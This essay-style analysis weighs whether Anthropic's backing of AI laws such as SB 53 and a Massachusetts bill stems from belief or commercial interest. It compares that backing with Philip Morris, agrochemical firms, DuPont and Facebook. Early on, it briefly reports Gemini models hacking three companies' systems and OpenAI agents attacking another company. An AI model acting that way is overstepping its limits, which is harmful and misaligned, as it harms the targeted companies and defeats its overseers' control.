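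The events of 2026 strengthened this motive. In his first pacing essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face "had happened to them", and acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided anything as serious partly through luck. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) lists failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, including Google's disclosure that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems. If the public also sees the incidents as one failure, a company's good record protects it less than it might hope.

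A commercial-first company also has this motive, perhaps more strongly than a safety-branded one. After a competitor's accident, Anthropic could gain customers who believed it was different, whereas a company without a reputation for safety would have trouble distinguishing itself.

### Avoiding a harsher law

A company may also accept a moderate law now because it fears a stricter one later. This differs from using voluntary promises to prevent any law, because the company expects some regulation and wants to influence what form it takes.

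A company may support a moderate law to make a harsher one less likely. Suppose the moderate law would cost it $10 million and the harsh one $60 million. If the moderate law fails, there is a 30% chance that a scandal will lead to the harsh one, so the expected cost is $18 million. If the moderate law passes, that chance falls to 10% and the expected cost is $15 million, so the company should support it. If the chances were only 15% and 5%, the expected costs would be $9 million without the moderate law and $12.5 million with it, and the company should oppose it. Support for this reason should grow with public anger, which would fit OpenAI's move toward outside testing after its agents had attacked another company. Any company that puts commercial interests first could make the same calculation.

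Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 contains a hint of this reasoning. Anthropic said the choice was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow", and criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. But a company that supported a mild law to avoid a severe one would not want stricter laws to follow, and Amodei has argued for them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described transparency laws as a way to collect evidence for later, stricter ones. He thought that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most serious risks. By 2026 he wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, and he warned that the most powerful systems might eventually need controls closer to those on nuclear materials.

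Amodei had a commercial reason to care how a government power to block AI models was written. The US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that could make those dangers worse. He also asked for protection against political favoritism. A strict law with stated limits could be better for business than an official who can act without them.

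### One national rule

Fifty state laws could require fifty sets of reports, with different definitions and deadlines. One federal law would be cheaper to follow, even if it were somewhat stricter than the average state law. Commercial-first companies fully share this motive, as OpenAI, Google and Meta showed by supporting federal preemption of state laws. Anthropic shares it too, and asked for a federal transparency standard to ensure consistency across the country.

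But a company that wanted only to save money would prefer no rules to one federal rule. It would have supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. It would also want federal law to stop states from adding requirements. The wish for a single rule explains why Anthropic would like Congress to act, but not why it supports state laws while Congress does nothing.

### The account based on belief

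A company could have all these motives without fearing AI. Another explanation for Anthropic's positions is that its leaders do fear AI and want governments to help control it.

Amodei held such views before he could profit from them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that he was debating how to deal with dangerous superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit, he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*) that he mainly worked on safety, feared an arms race between AI developers, and hoped they could cooperate.

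An adviser Amodei hired that year proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of labs, which would eventually work with an international body. The adviser later told The New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei called for similar industry coordination nine years later, so he seems to have brought part of his policy to Anthropic from OpenAI.

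The same is true of some of his staff. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders say most employees had worked together before, including on safety research at OpenAI and Google. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, writes that many of his colleagues there were terrified of the systems they were building. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, had worked on these problems since before language models made money.

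Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Because people with no AI products to sell were also worried, it is hard to argue that the companies invented the fear to sell theirs.

Fear of AI doesn't determine a company's policy, however. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Amodei in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but a year later OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047. To want binding rules, Anthropic's leaders also needed a belief about what a worried company should do.

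Amodei calls that belief the "race to the top". In his second pacing essay, he says a careful company can make the whole industry safer in three ways. It can publish safety methods for others to copy, attract talented people whom competitors also want, and tell the public enough about the risks to improve oversight. He says the company should also argue for suitable laws, and that if the plan works, the world will be safer than it would be without the company. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that the plan works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

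It is hard to test whether the plan has worked. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic, but *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's business, notes that pressure from regulators could also explain why the frameworks are similar. The promises companies made to governments in Seoul support that explanation.

### When belief and interest agree

Karpf makes the strongest objection to this account. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but also that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise any that got in the company's way. On this view, Amodei could, without lying to anyone, consider several honest ideas for reducing risk and find the profitable ones the most convincing.

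In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), who helped invent modern AI, describes making a similar mistake. He says that for years he played down AI's dangers through motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue work he loved. He now sees each American company claiming that only it will use the technology morally. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, likewise interprets Amodei's call for pacing as self-deception.

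The race to the top is especially open to this objection. If a careful company has more influence when it leads, then nearly anything that helps Anthropic win customers also serves its mission. Its leaders would rarely have to choose between profit and the mission, and might not notice if they had started putting profit first. Amodei saw a similar overlap before Anthropic existed; *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) records his view that the most valuable safety research was also useful for solving present-day problems.

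Bengio's interest in his work led him to minimize the danger of AI, as one would expect of somebody who builds it, whereas Amodei emphasizes the danger. Amodei's statements from 2013 and 2017 are good evidence that he really believes AI is dangerous. They are much weaker evidence for his belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which he has had a large financial interest in believing since he co-founded the company. His support for regulation could follow from either belief, but the two would lead him to different positions on a law that made AI safer but made Anthropic lose its lead.

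## What happened in other industries when a company asked to be regulated?

Companies in other industries have also asked governments to regulate them, and in a few cases internal papers or later events help explain why. The best evidence is about the cigarette maker Philip Morris, because lawsuits forced it to publish its files. The motives of agrochemical companies, DuPont and Facebook are harder to establish. Each company stood to gain from its request, and in at least one case the public also benefited greatly.

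### Philip Morris changes sides

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority to regulate cigarettes as devices that deliver a drug, nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Soon after winning, Philip Morris began campaigning for FDA regulation.

Only three years earlier, the company had fought a much milder rule, a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to disclose the ingredients of each brand. *Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) describes how the company hired a consultant, who recruited fuel sellers and convenience stores to object. It also paid for a poll to find the most persuasive arguments. The most popular, which 75% of smokers and 68% of nonsmokers thought was good, was that it made no sense for 50 states to have 50 sets of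 disclosure rules.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) studied about 3,000 of the company's internal documents, mostly from 2000 and 2001, to learn why it changed its position. In public, Philip Morris said regulation would make its business more predictable and help ensure that only informed adults smoked. The company had tested possible explanations for its support on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones.

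Internally, the company's main reason for supporting regulation was its reputation. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate corporation again. Its bad name was hurting its stock price, political influence and employees' morale. A company poll that month found that the share of adults with an unfavorable view of Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when they knew it supported FDA regulation.

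The company also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. Mark Berlind, one of its lawyers, recommended in an internal paper that the company support regulation to preserve the status quo, according to Landman, who writes for the watchdog site PR Watch.

Lawsuits gave Philip Morris another reason to support regulation. Elias, Hendlin and Ling report in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (2018) that the tobacco industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive, but that Philip Morris was the first major company to admit it, in 2000. By then the industry had agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years, and the federal government was suing it for fraud. Philip Morris argued that it could be liable only if the fraud was likely to continue, and offered the health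 warnings on its new website as proof that the fraud would not. McDaniel and Malone add that the company also cited its support for FDA regulation in that case as evidence that it had changed. The judge ruled in 2006 that the deception was likely to continue.

### What it asked for in private

Philip Morris said it wanted "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. The policy paper it published in 2001 left out one of its main conditions, which was that Congress keep the protection cigarette makers had under a 1965 federal law. That law barred states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had interpreted it as blocking some lawsuits against the companies. When Senate staff drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed this protection, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill any such bill.

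The company also tried to hide its support for bills it liked. Parrish told *The Washington Post* in June 2001 that Philip Morris had significant problems with a House bill and did not back it. But the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter to colleagues and an op-ed for the bill's sponsor.

Philip Morris's competitors opposed the bills. The company publicly called them obstructionists but privately found their opposition useful. One of its lawyers told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the bills would look less like a favor to the tobacco industry. Opposition from the rest of an industry is therefore weak evidence that a bill is strict, or that the one company supporting it is sincere. This also applies to Anthropic's lone endorsement of SB 53.

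### The Institute of Medicine committee

Philip Morris also tried to shape the science behind the rules. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a respected body that advises the US government, how to assess cigarettes that might be less harmful. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, reconstructed the company's approach from about 1,000 industry documents and the institute's own records:

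1. The company's law firm telephoned the study director to find out how the committee worked and where companies could contribute.
2. Company scientists wrote that the committee seemed to lack experts on cigarettes, and offered their own help. One of them drew up a list of alternative members, all with ties to the industry.
3. The institute invited the big tobacco companies to share information. Philip Morris sent six speakers, whose talks its lawyers had vetted, and later answered 12 written questions.
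4. A few months before the report came out, the company invited nine committee members to apply for its research grants. One planned to apply, but the president of his university stopped him.

The report appeared in February 2001, and Philip Morris was delighted. The company had argued that any new cigarette no more harmful than existing ones should be allowed to be sold, and the committee recommended something very similar. The company's head of federal lobbying wrote that the report's principles "appear to track so well with our position". But the committee set stricter tests than the company had proposed. It also rejected judging a product only by its effect on individual smokers, since a safer cigarette could still do harm if it discouraged people from quitting.

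Tan and colleagues caution that the documents can't show that Philip Morris changed the committee's conclusions, which might have been the same without the company's involvement. But the documents do show that the company treated a scientific inquiry as a chance to influence future regulation. Little independent research on safer cigarettes existed at the time, so the companies could supply their own.

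### What the 2009 tobacco law did

The 2001 bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stricter bill that leading health groups also supported, but it passed only the Senate. McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company knew the bill would fail and mainly wanted to be seen with the health groups. That suspicion looks weaker now, because the company kept supporting similar legislation until it became law in June 2009.

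The law gave Philip Morris only part of what it had wanted in 2001. The table compares what the company wanted, according to McDaniel and Malone and to Tan and colleagues, with the law's main provisions described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA can't ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero |
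| Taste | No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit on the FDA |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Larger warnings, with pictures allowed |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned them |
| Products sold as less harmful | Judge them by the effect on individual smokers | The FDA must also consider the whole population |
| Other new products | Allow them if they are no more harmful than existing ones | An easier route for products "substantially equivalent" to existing ones |

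The law also banned every added flavor except menthol. The Congressional Research Service says many people saw that exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of the market, and more than three-quarters of African American smokers used them.

R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38% of the market, opposed the law. The Congressional Research Service thought they feared it would lock in the lead of Philip Morris, which had about half the market. With little advertising, smokers would tend to choose the brand they already knew, usually Marlboro. The fear was reasonable. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, compared countries that banned tobacco advertising between 2001 and 2017 with countries that didn't. Bans raised a standard index of market concentration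 by 0.06, or 13% of its average value. But limited restrictions had little or no effect, and the American law stopped well short of a full ban.

Philip Morris did not pull further ahead. Its parent company, Altria, had 46.9% of the cigarette market in the early 2020s, and Marlboro's share was about the same as in 2011, according to *Altria*, from the investment newsletter Invariant. Marlboro's share then slipped to 40.5% in 2025, according to Zacks' *Can Altria's Marlboro Brand Power Sustain Its Market Share?*. Cheap brands took much of the business. The law may still have helped the company, which might have lost more without it.

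The law may have done more to protect established companies as a group. By June 2012 they had submitted 3,303 applications for products that they called substantially equivalent to existing ones, and none for an entirely new tobacco product. The FDA had not decided any of these applications by that November. Altria's cigarette business remains extremely profitable, and in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) the company still asks for more enforcement against illicit products and for "a level playing field for all manufacturers". Reynolds and Lorillard had also asked for a level playing field when they opposed Philip Morris's bill.

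The public gained too, though people disagree about how much. Health groups had asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes since the late 1970s, and the law ended the "light" label, which had led many smokers to think those cigarettes were safer. Other public health experts told Democracy Now! that Philip Morris had largely shaped the law. They also had reason to worry because the company's own polling had found that 63% of Americans thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe.

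The documents show that in 2000 and 2001 Philip Morris executives wanted regulation to repair the company's image, protect it in court and prevent something worse. They don't show why the company later accepted stricter terms. When McDaniel and Malone searched the archive in 2004, it held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004.

### Agrochemical companies and their own old products

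In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta said the pesticide was too dangerous for the environment, but the company had once held the patent and been the only seller. Perlman (2019) argues in *For Safety or Profit?* that companies routinely make such requests to clear the market for newer products that are still under patent.

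An example with invented numbers shows how a company can profit from a ban on its own product. A company's patented pesticide earns it $50 million a year. When the patent expires, other manufacturers sell cheap copies and the company's profit drops to $5 million. The company also has a new patented pesticide, which would earn $20 million in competition with the copies and $45 million if the government banned the old product. A ban would therefore cost the company $5 million on the old pesticide and earn it $25 million more on the new one. The company would have opposed the same ban before the patent expired, even though the pesticide was just as dangerous then, because the ban would have replaced a profit of at least $50 million with one of $45 million.

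Perlman developed a formal model of when companies will seek stricter standards for their own products, and how they can obtain those standards by choosing which scientific information to give regulators. She tested it on two decades of changes to American agrochemical standards and on companies' petitions for changes. She found that standards routinely became stricter for older, less lucrative products, and that companies had lobbied for stricter standards on their own less profitable products.

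The first finding could have an innocent explanation, since older pesticides may be more dangerous. The petitions are harder to explain that way, because the companies asked for the restrictions themselves. A company concerned only about safety would report a danger whenever it found one, even while the product was still making money.

The companies with new patents gained from these rules, while makers of generic copies lost and farmers probably paid more. The public may still have benefited, because evidence that a company supplies for selfish reasons can be true. Ignoring such evidence might leave a harmful chemical on the market, but a regulator that relied on it would learn about the dangers of old products promptly and those of new ones late.

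### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory and opposed regulation for years, though it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

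In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses far beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

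DuPont had good commercial reasons to support a ban. CFCs were cheap and many companies made them, while substitutes would sell for more and DuPont was well placed to supply them. An international agreement would also stop foreign competitors from selling CFCs to the customers DuPont gave up. Denicolò attributes the company's lobbying to patents on the substitutes, which fits these facts.

Yet the public benefit was large. Governments later turned the limits into a near-total phase-out, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down too, but few people would consider DuPont's profits a reason to undo the original ban.

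DuPont's motive is less certain than Philip Morris's. In 1988 it changed its position within weeks of new scientific findings, which suggests that the evidence mattered. But those findings also made stricter regulation much more likely, and a company interested only in profit would have responded to that too. DuPont's research on substitutes made it easier for the company to accept the science and for governments to ban CFCs.

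### Facebook's advertisements

In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. Facebook, now called Meta, was under heavy criticism for its handling of all four. It then spent a lot on advertisements saying that it supported updated internet regulations and that Congress had not passed comprehensive ones since 1996.

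American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, and critics said smaller companies would struggle to build them. But he also suggested that the requirements could vary with a platform's size, which would have reduced the burden on small competitors.

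Congress did not adopt the proposals, so neither Facebook nor the public gained from the rules, though Facebook may have gained some goodwill by asking for them. Later in 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released thousands of pages of internal documents, including research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The documents showed that the company knew more about such harms than it had told the public, but they revealed less about why it had bought the advertisements.

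In January 2025, after Donald Trump won the presidency again, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its content rules and work with Trump to resist foreign governments that were "pushing to censor more". He criticized Europe for passing roughly the kind of laws he had once asked governments to write. He may have changed his mind about free speech. But the company asked for content regulation when politicians were angry about harmful posts and opposed it when the party in power was angry about moderation, which is also what one would expect from a strategic company.

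### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tobacco companies denied a harm they knew about. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how the industry knew for decades that its products were addictive and caused cancer, hid its findings and paid for research to distract from them. Safety-branded AI companies do almost the opposite by publicizing a danger that many people doubt. Philip Morris turned to regulation to recover from having lied, whereas Anthropic has asked for it while building its reputation.

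A company can admit a danger without acting in good faith, though. Philip Morris admitted that nicotine was addictive when the admission had become more useful in court than denial. An AI company could likewise warn about risks so that it could later say everyone knew about them. Anthropic's position on lawsuits counts against this explanation, because it opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers, whereas Philip Morris fought to keep a law that protected it from some claims.

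The tobacco case is more relevant to who supplies the science. Regulators needed ways to test new cigarettes, and the companies already had some. Similarly, AI developers have designed many of the tests and safety frameworks that lawmakers now want to require. Gilmore and colleagues argue that a company's conflict of interest comes from its need for profit, whatever it sells, and that governments should keep affected companies out of policymaking unless consulting them is strictly necessary. That would be difficult for AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But a legislature can use a company's evidence without letting the company choose the standard. The Institute of Medicine partly did this when it insisted on considering the whole population.

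These cases also can't show how often companies have selfish reasons for asking to be regulated. Philip Morris's papers are public because the company was sued for deceiving people. A company that asked for a law in good faith would be less likely to end up in court, so historians would seldom read its files. Philip Morris's papers also came out too late to help the legislators judging its proposals in 2000 and 2001.

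Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable archive of their lobbying. Perlman's method is more practical for now, because it relies on a pattern in a company's public requests rather than an admission of motive. An agrochemical company reveals something about its motives if it finds dangers mainly in products that no longer make it money, and an AI developer would too if the rules it proposed applied mainly to kinds of models it didn't sell.

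## Do the rules these companies ask for burden them, or mainly their rivals?

Most of the rules Anthropic has backed would bind Anthropic and its largest competitors but barely affect small developers. They would therefore do little to hold back start-ups, although critics often accuse Anthropic of using them for that purpose. The accusation is more plausible for limits on open-weight models and chip exports, which would mostly burden other companies.

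### Who has to comply

California's SB 53 applies in full only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, a 2026 economic development bill with a chapter on AI, copies both thresholds. The federal framework that Amodei released with his June 2026 essay has a similar design.

| Rule | Computing used to train a model | Size of company | Main duties |
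|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | The same, plus risk reports, yearly audits and frequent outside evaluations |
| Anthropic's federal framework | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Testing, outside evaluation and security; government can block a release |

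None of these texts names a company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates for coverage, and Microsoft and Amazon probably qualify. Both state texts count the revenue of affiliates, so Google couldn't avoid the rules by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

SB 53 exempts smaller companies only in part. A developer that passes only the computing threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. These duties cost little compared with training the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that SB 1047 covered models that passed the same computing threshold and also cost over $100 million to train.

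Anthropic's federal framework sets the computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which would cover models that were cheaper to train. The EU's AI Act already uses that figure to identify its riskiest class of general-purpose models, so Anthropic need not have chosen it to target particular rivals. The research spending condition is more suspicious, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales that might one day threaten Anthropic. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state lobbying, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED replied that a handful arguably could soon, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. The thresholds would exempt ordinary start-ups but not one that became a serious competitor at the frontier. There is a safety reason to cover such a start-up, because its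 models could be as dangerous as an established company's.

### What Massachusetts would add

SB 53 asked Anthropic for little that it wasn't already doing. Massachusetts would ask for more. An amendment of July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added three duties for large developers:

- Every 180 days, publish a report on the catastrophic risks of the company's models, including any internal model much more capable than those it has released.
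- Every year, hire an independent auditor to check compliance with most of the law's other requirements.
- At least every 120 days, have outsiders evaluate the models for each type of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had a head start here too. Amodei linked to a redacted risk report from August 2026 in his first pacing essay, and the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But a company can set the terms for evaluators it invites. Under the amendment, evaluators would get unredacted documents and access to the most capable models, and they would publish any disagreement with the company's risk estimate. These requirements would be a real burden for a company whose sales depend on its reputation for safety.

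The amendment closely resembles Anthropic's federal framework, published about six weeks earlier. Both call for regular risk reports, separate outside evaluations, and government help in building up a supply of qualified evaluators. The resemblance fits the complaint that Anthropic gets its own practices written into law, though it doesn't show who drafted the amendment.

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposed Massachusetts amendment "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers lawmakers fear. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the yearly audit in Illinois to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. Google also disagreed with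 Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come from preparing for the evaluators and answering their questions.

The AI provisions may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill has none, that negotiators were still stuck on December 3, and that the bill dies if the two chambers don't agree by January 5.

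### The capture argument

The argument over who gains from such rules resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed it.

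Sacks repeated his accusation that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He added that American companies would fall behind because China would not impose the same constraints on itself.

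"You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told the New York Post (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That benefit must be weighed against the company's own compliance costs.

Amodei answered on X that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He wrote that Anthropic works hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller companies an advantage. He pointed to the exemptions based on revenue, training cost and capability. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive.

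The texts of the rules mostly support what Amodei says about start-ups. A company with $100 million in revenue would have almost nothing to do under any of them, while Anthropic would have to comply in full. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could also comply easily because they already had similar practices, and Google and Microsoft have far more money than Anthropic. But Amodei's description is no longer accurate once a smaller competitor crosses the threshold, because it then has the same duties as companies many times its size.

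Sacks's warning about queues is stronger, though it applies to Anthropic's federal proposals and not to SB 53 or the Massachusetts bill. An agency that has to test models before release could fall behind. Google could rely on income from its other businesses while a model waited, but a company with one important product might run out of money. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000. He grants that big chains probably find compliance easier, but thinks the public is better off with food safety rules. This is a good defense of regulation, but it doesn't settle whether the chains had a selfish reason to support it.

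Critics are also right that companies' own practices tend to become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the toughest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. But the leading developers shared these practices, so the laws gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over OpenAI or Google. The laws would be more likely to burden a newcomer, which would have to adapt to methods the established companies had chosen.

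Some provisions in the state legislation could let the large companies weaken the rules together. Both SB 53 and the Massachusetts bill call for developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers will have the most influence over that consensus. In Massachusetts, a developer would choose its own evaluators and could pay them unless the state found other funding. The payment couldn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again might still be lenient. The attorney general could also rate evaluators partly on feedback from the developers they examined. Anthropic would be one of several companies to benefit from this kind of industry capture.

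### What would compliance cost?

The original Massachusetts text would have set up a commission to study outside audits, including their fiscal impact. The July amendment deleted the commission and required the audits. Suppose the reports, the audit and at least three rounds of evaluation cost a company $20 million a year, an invented figure. The table compares a company at the revenue threshold with Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites.

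| Cost | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $65 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance program of $20 million a year | 4% of revenue | 0.03% of revenue |
| Largest Massachusetts fine for a repeated violation, $3 million | 0.6% | 0.005% |
| Two-week delay of a model that would raise yearly revenue by 5% | $1 million, or 0.2% | $125 million, or 0.2% |

The last row is 5% of yearly revenue multiplied by 2/52. For Anthropic, 5% of $65 billion is $3.25 billion, and two weeks' worth of that is $125 million.

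The $20 million is a guess, but the comparison between the companies doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's revenue is 130 times the threshold, so any fixed cost is 130 times as large a share of revenue for a company just over the threshold. The gap would be smaller if that company had fewer models to evaluate. Still, the critics are right that the need for a compliance department favors large companies, and a threshold only changes which companies are at a disadvantage.

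A fixed cost would be an even smaller share of revenue for Google and Microsoft, which earn several times as much as Anthropic. If the aim were to burden poorer competitors with paperwork, Google would have more reason than Anthropic to support the Massachusetts bill, yet Google opposes it. In the economic models, a fixed cost raises the remaining companies' profits only if a competitor leaves the market, and a cost of $20 million wouldn't force out any of the leading developers.

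A delay costs both companies the same share of revenue, which is much more in dollars for Anthropic. Anthropic's federal framework also ties fines to global annual revenue. If the rate were 1%, the smaller company would pay $5 million and Anthropic would pay $650 million. A company trying to hurt smaller competitors would have done better to ask for flat fines like California's.

### Open-weight models

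A rule can apply to every company and still be much harder for one kind to follow. In June, Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards. Anthropic could reverse a release by switching off access to the model, but Meta couldn't recall an open-weight model. A regulator would probably demand stronger evidence before allowing a release it couldn't reverse.

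The security argument for treating open models differently is sound. The Assembly committee warns that people can easily alter a model whose code and parameters are available, and could use it for things like targeted propaganda. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and improve its safeguards later. One disadvantage of closed models, the committee adds, is that independent experts can't examine how they work.

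Anthropic has an equally clear commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models, and customers who can run a good open model have less reason to pay its prices. Sacks says that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks himself thinks it is too powerful to centralize. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He adds that these models only partly prevent power from being concentrated, because running them still takes a lot of computing.

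The thresholds in Anthropic's federal framework do not single out open-weight models, and would exempt an open-weight model released by a small university group or start-up. A company trying to eliminate competition from free models would probably have asked for a ban on publishing powerful models, or at least for a much lower threshold. But much depends on what Amodei's "rules of the road" would mean in practice. For example, a rule could allow a developer to release a model after showing that it wasn't dangerous even with its safeguards removed. If Anthropic opposed such a rule, its commercial motive would become much harder to dismiss.

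### Chip exports

American export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain them. In his second pacing essay, he asked for three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Nvidia would lose customers and Chinese developers would lose computing power. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, would face weaker foreign competition and might find chips easier to buy.

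Of all the policies Anthropic supports, export controls best fit the account of raising rivals' costs, but there is also a serious security argument for them. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state could build powerful AI first, and the controls are part of his answer to Sacks's objection about China. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some subjects, such as labeling AI-generated content.

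Anthropic could support export controls for security or commercial reasons, so its support reveals little about its motives. The controls help Anthropic compete with China and Nvidia's Chinese customers, but they help OpenAI and Google, its closest American rivals, just as much.

### Rules that reward safety

Amodei's proposal for slowing frontier AI development has a subtler advantage for his company. In September he suggested two ways to do it. A government could limit the computing power companies use for research on new capabilities, or it could block models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh thinks the choice matters to Nvidia because a limit on computing would directly reduce demand for chips. Parekh also describes the result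 as close to a license to train.

A limit on computing would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Under capability thresholds, the company with the best safety research would win approval first and could sell the most capable model while its competitors were still trying to satisfy the agency. Amodei's reason for preferring thresholds is that they reward companies for making models safer instead of merely slowing them down. That is a good reason, but thresholds would also give Anthropic a commercial advantage if it is as far ahead on safety as it believes.

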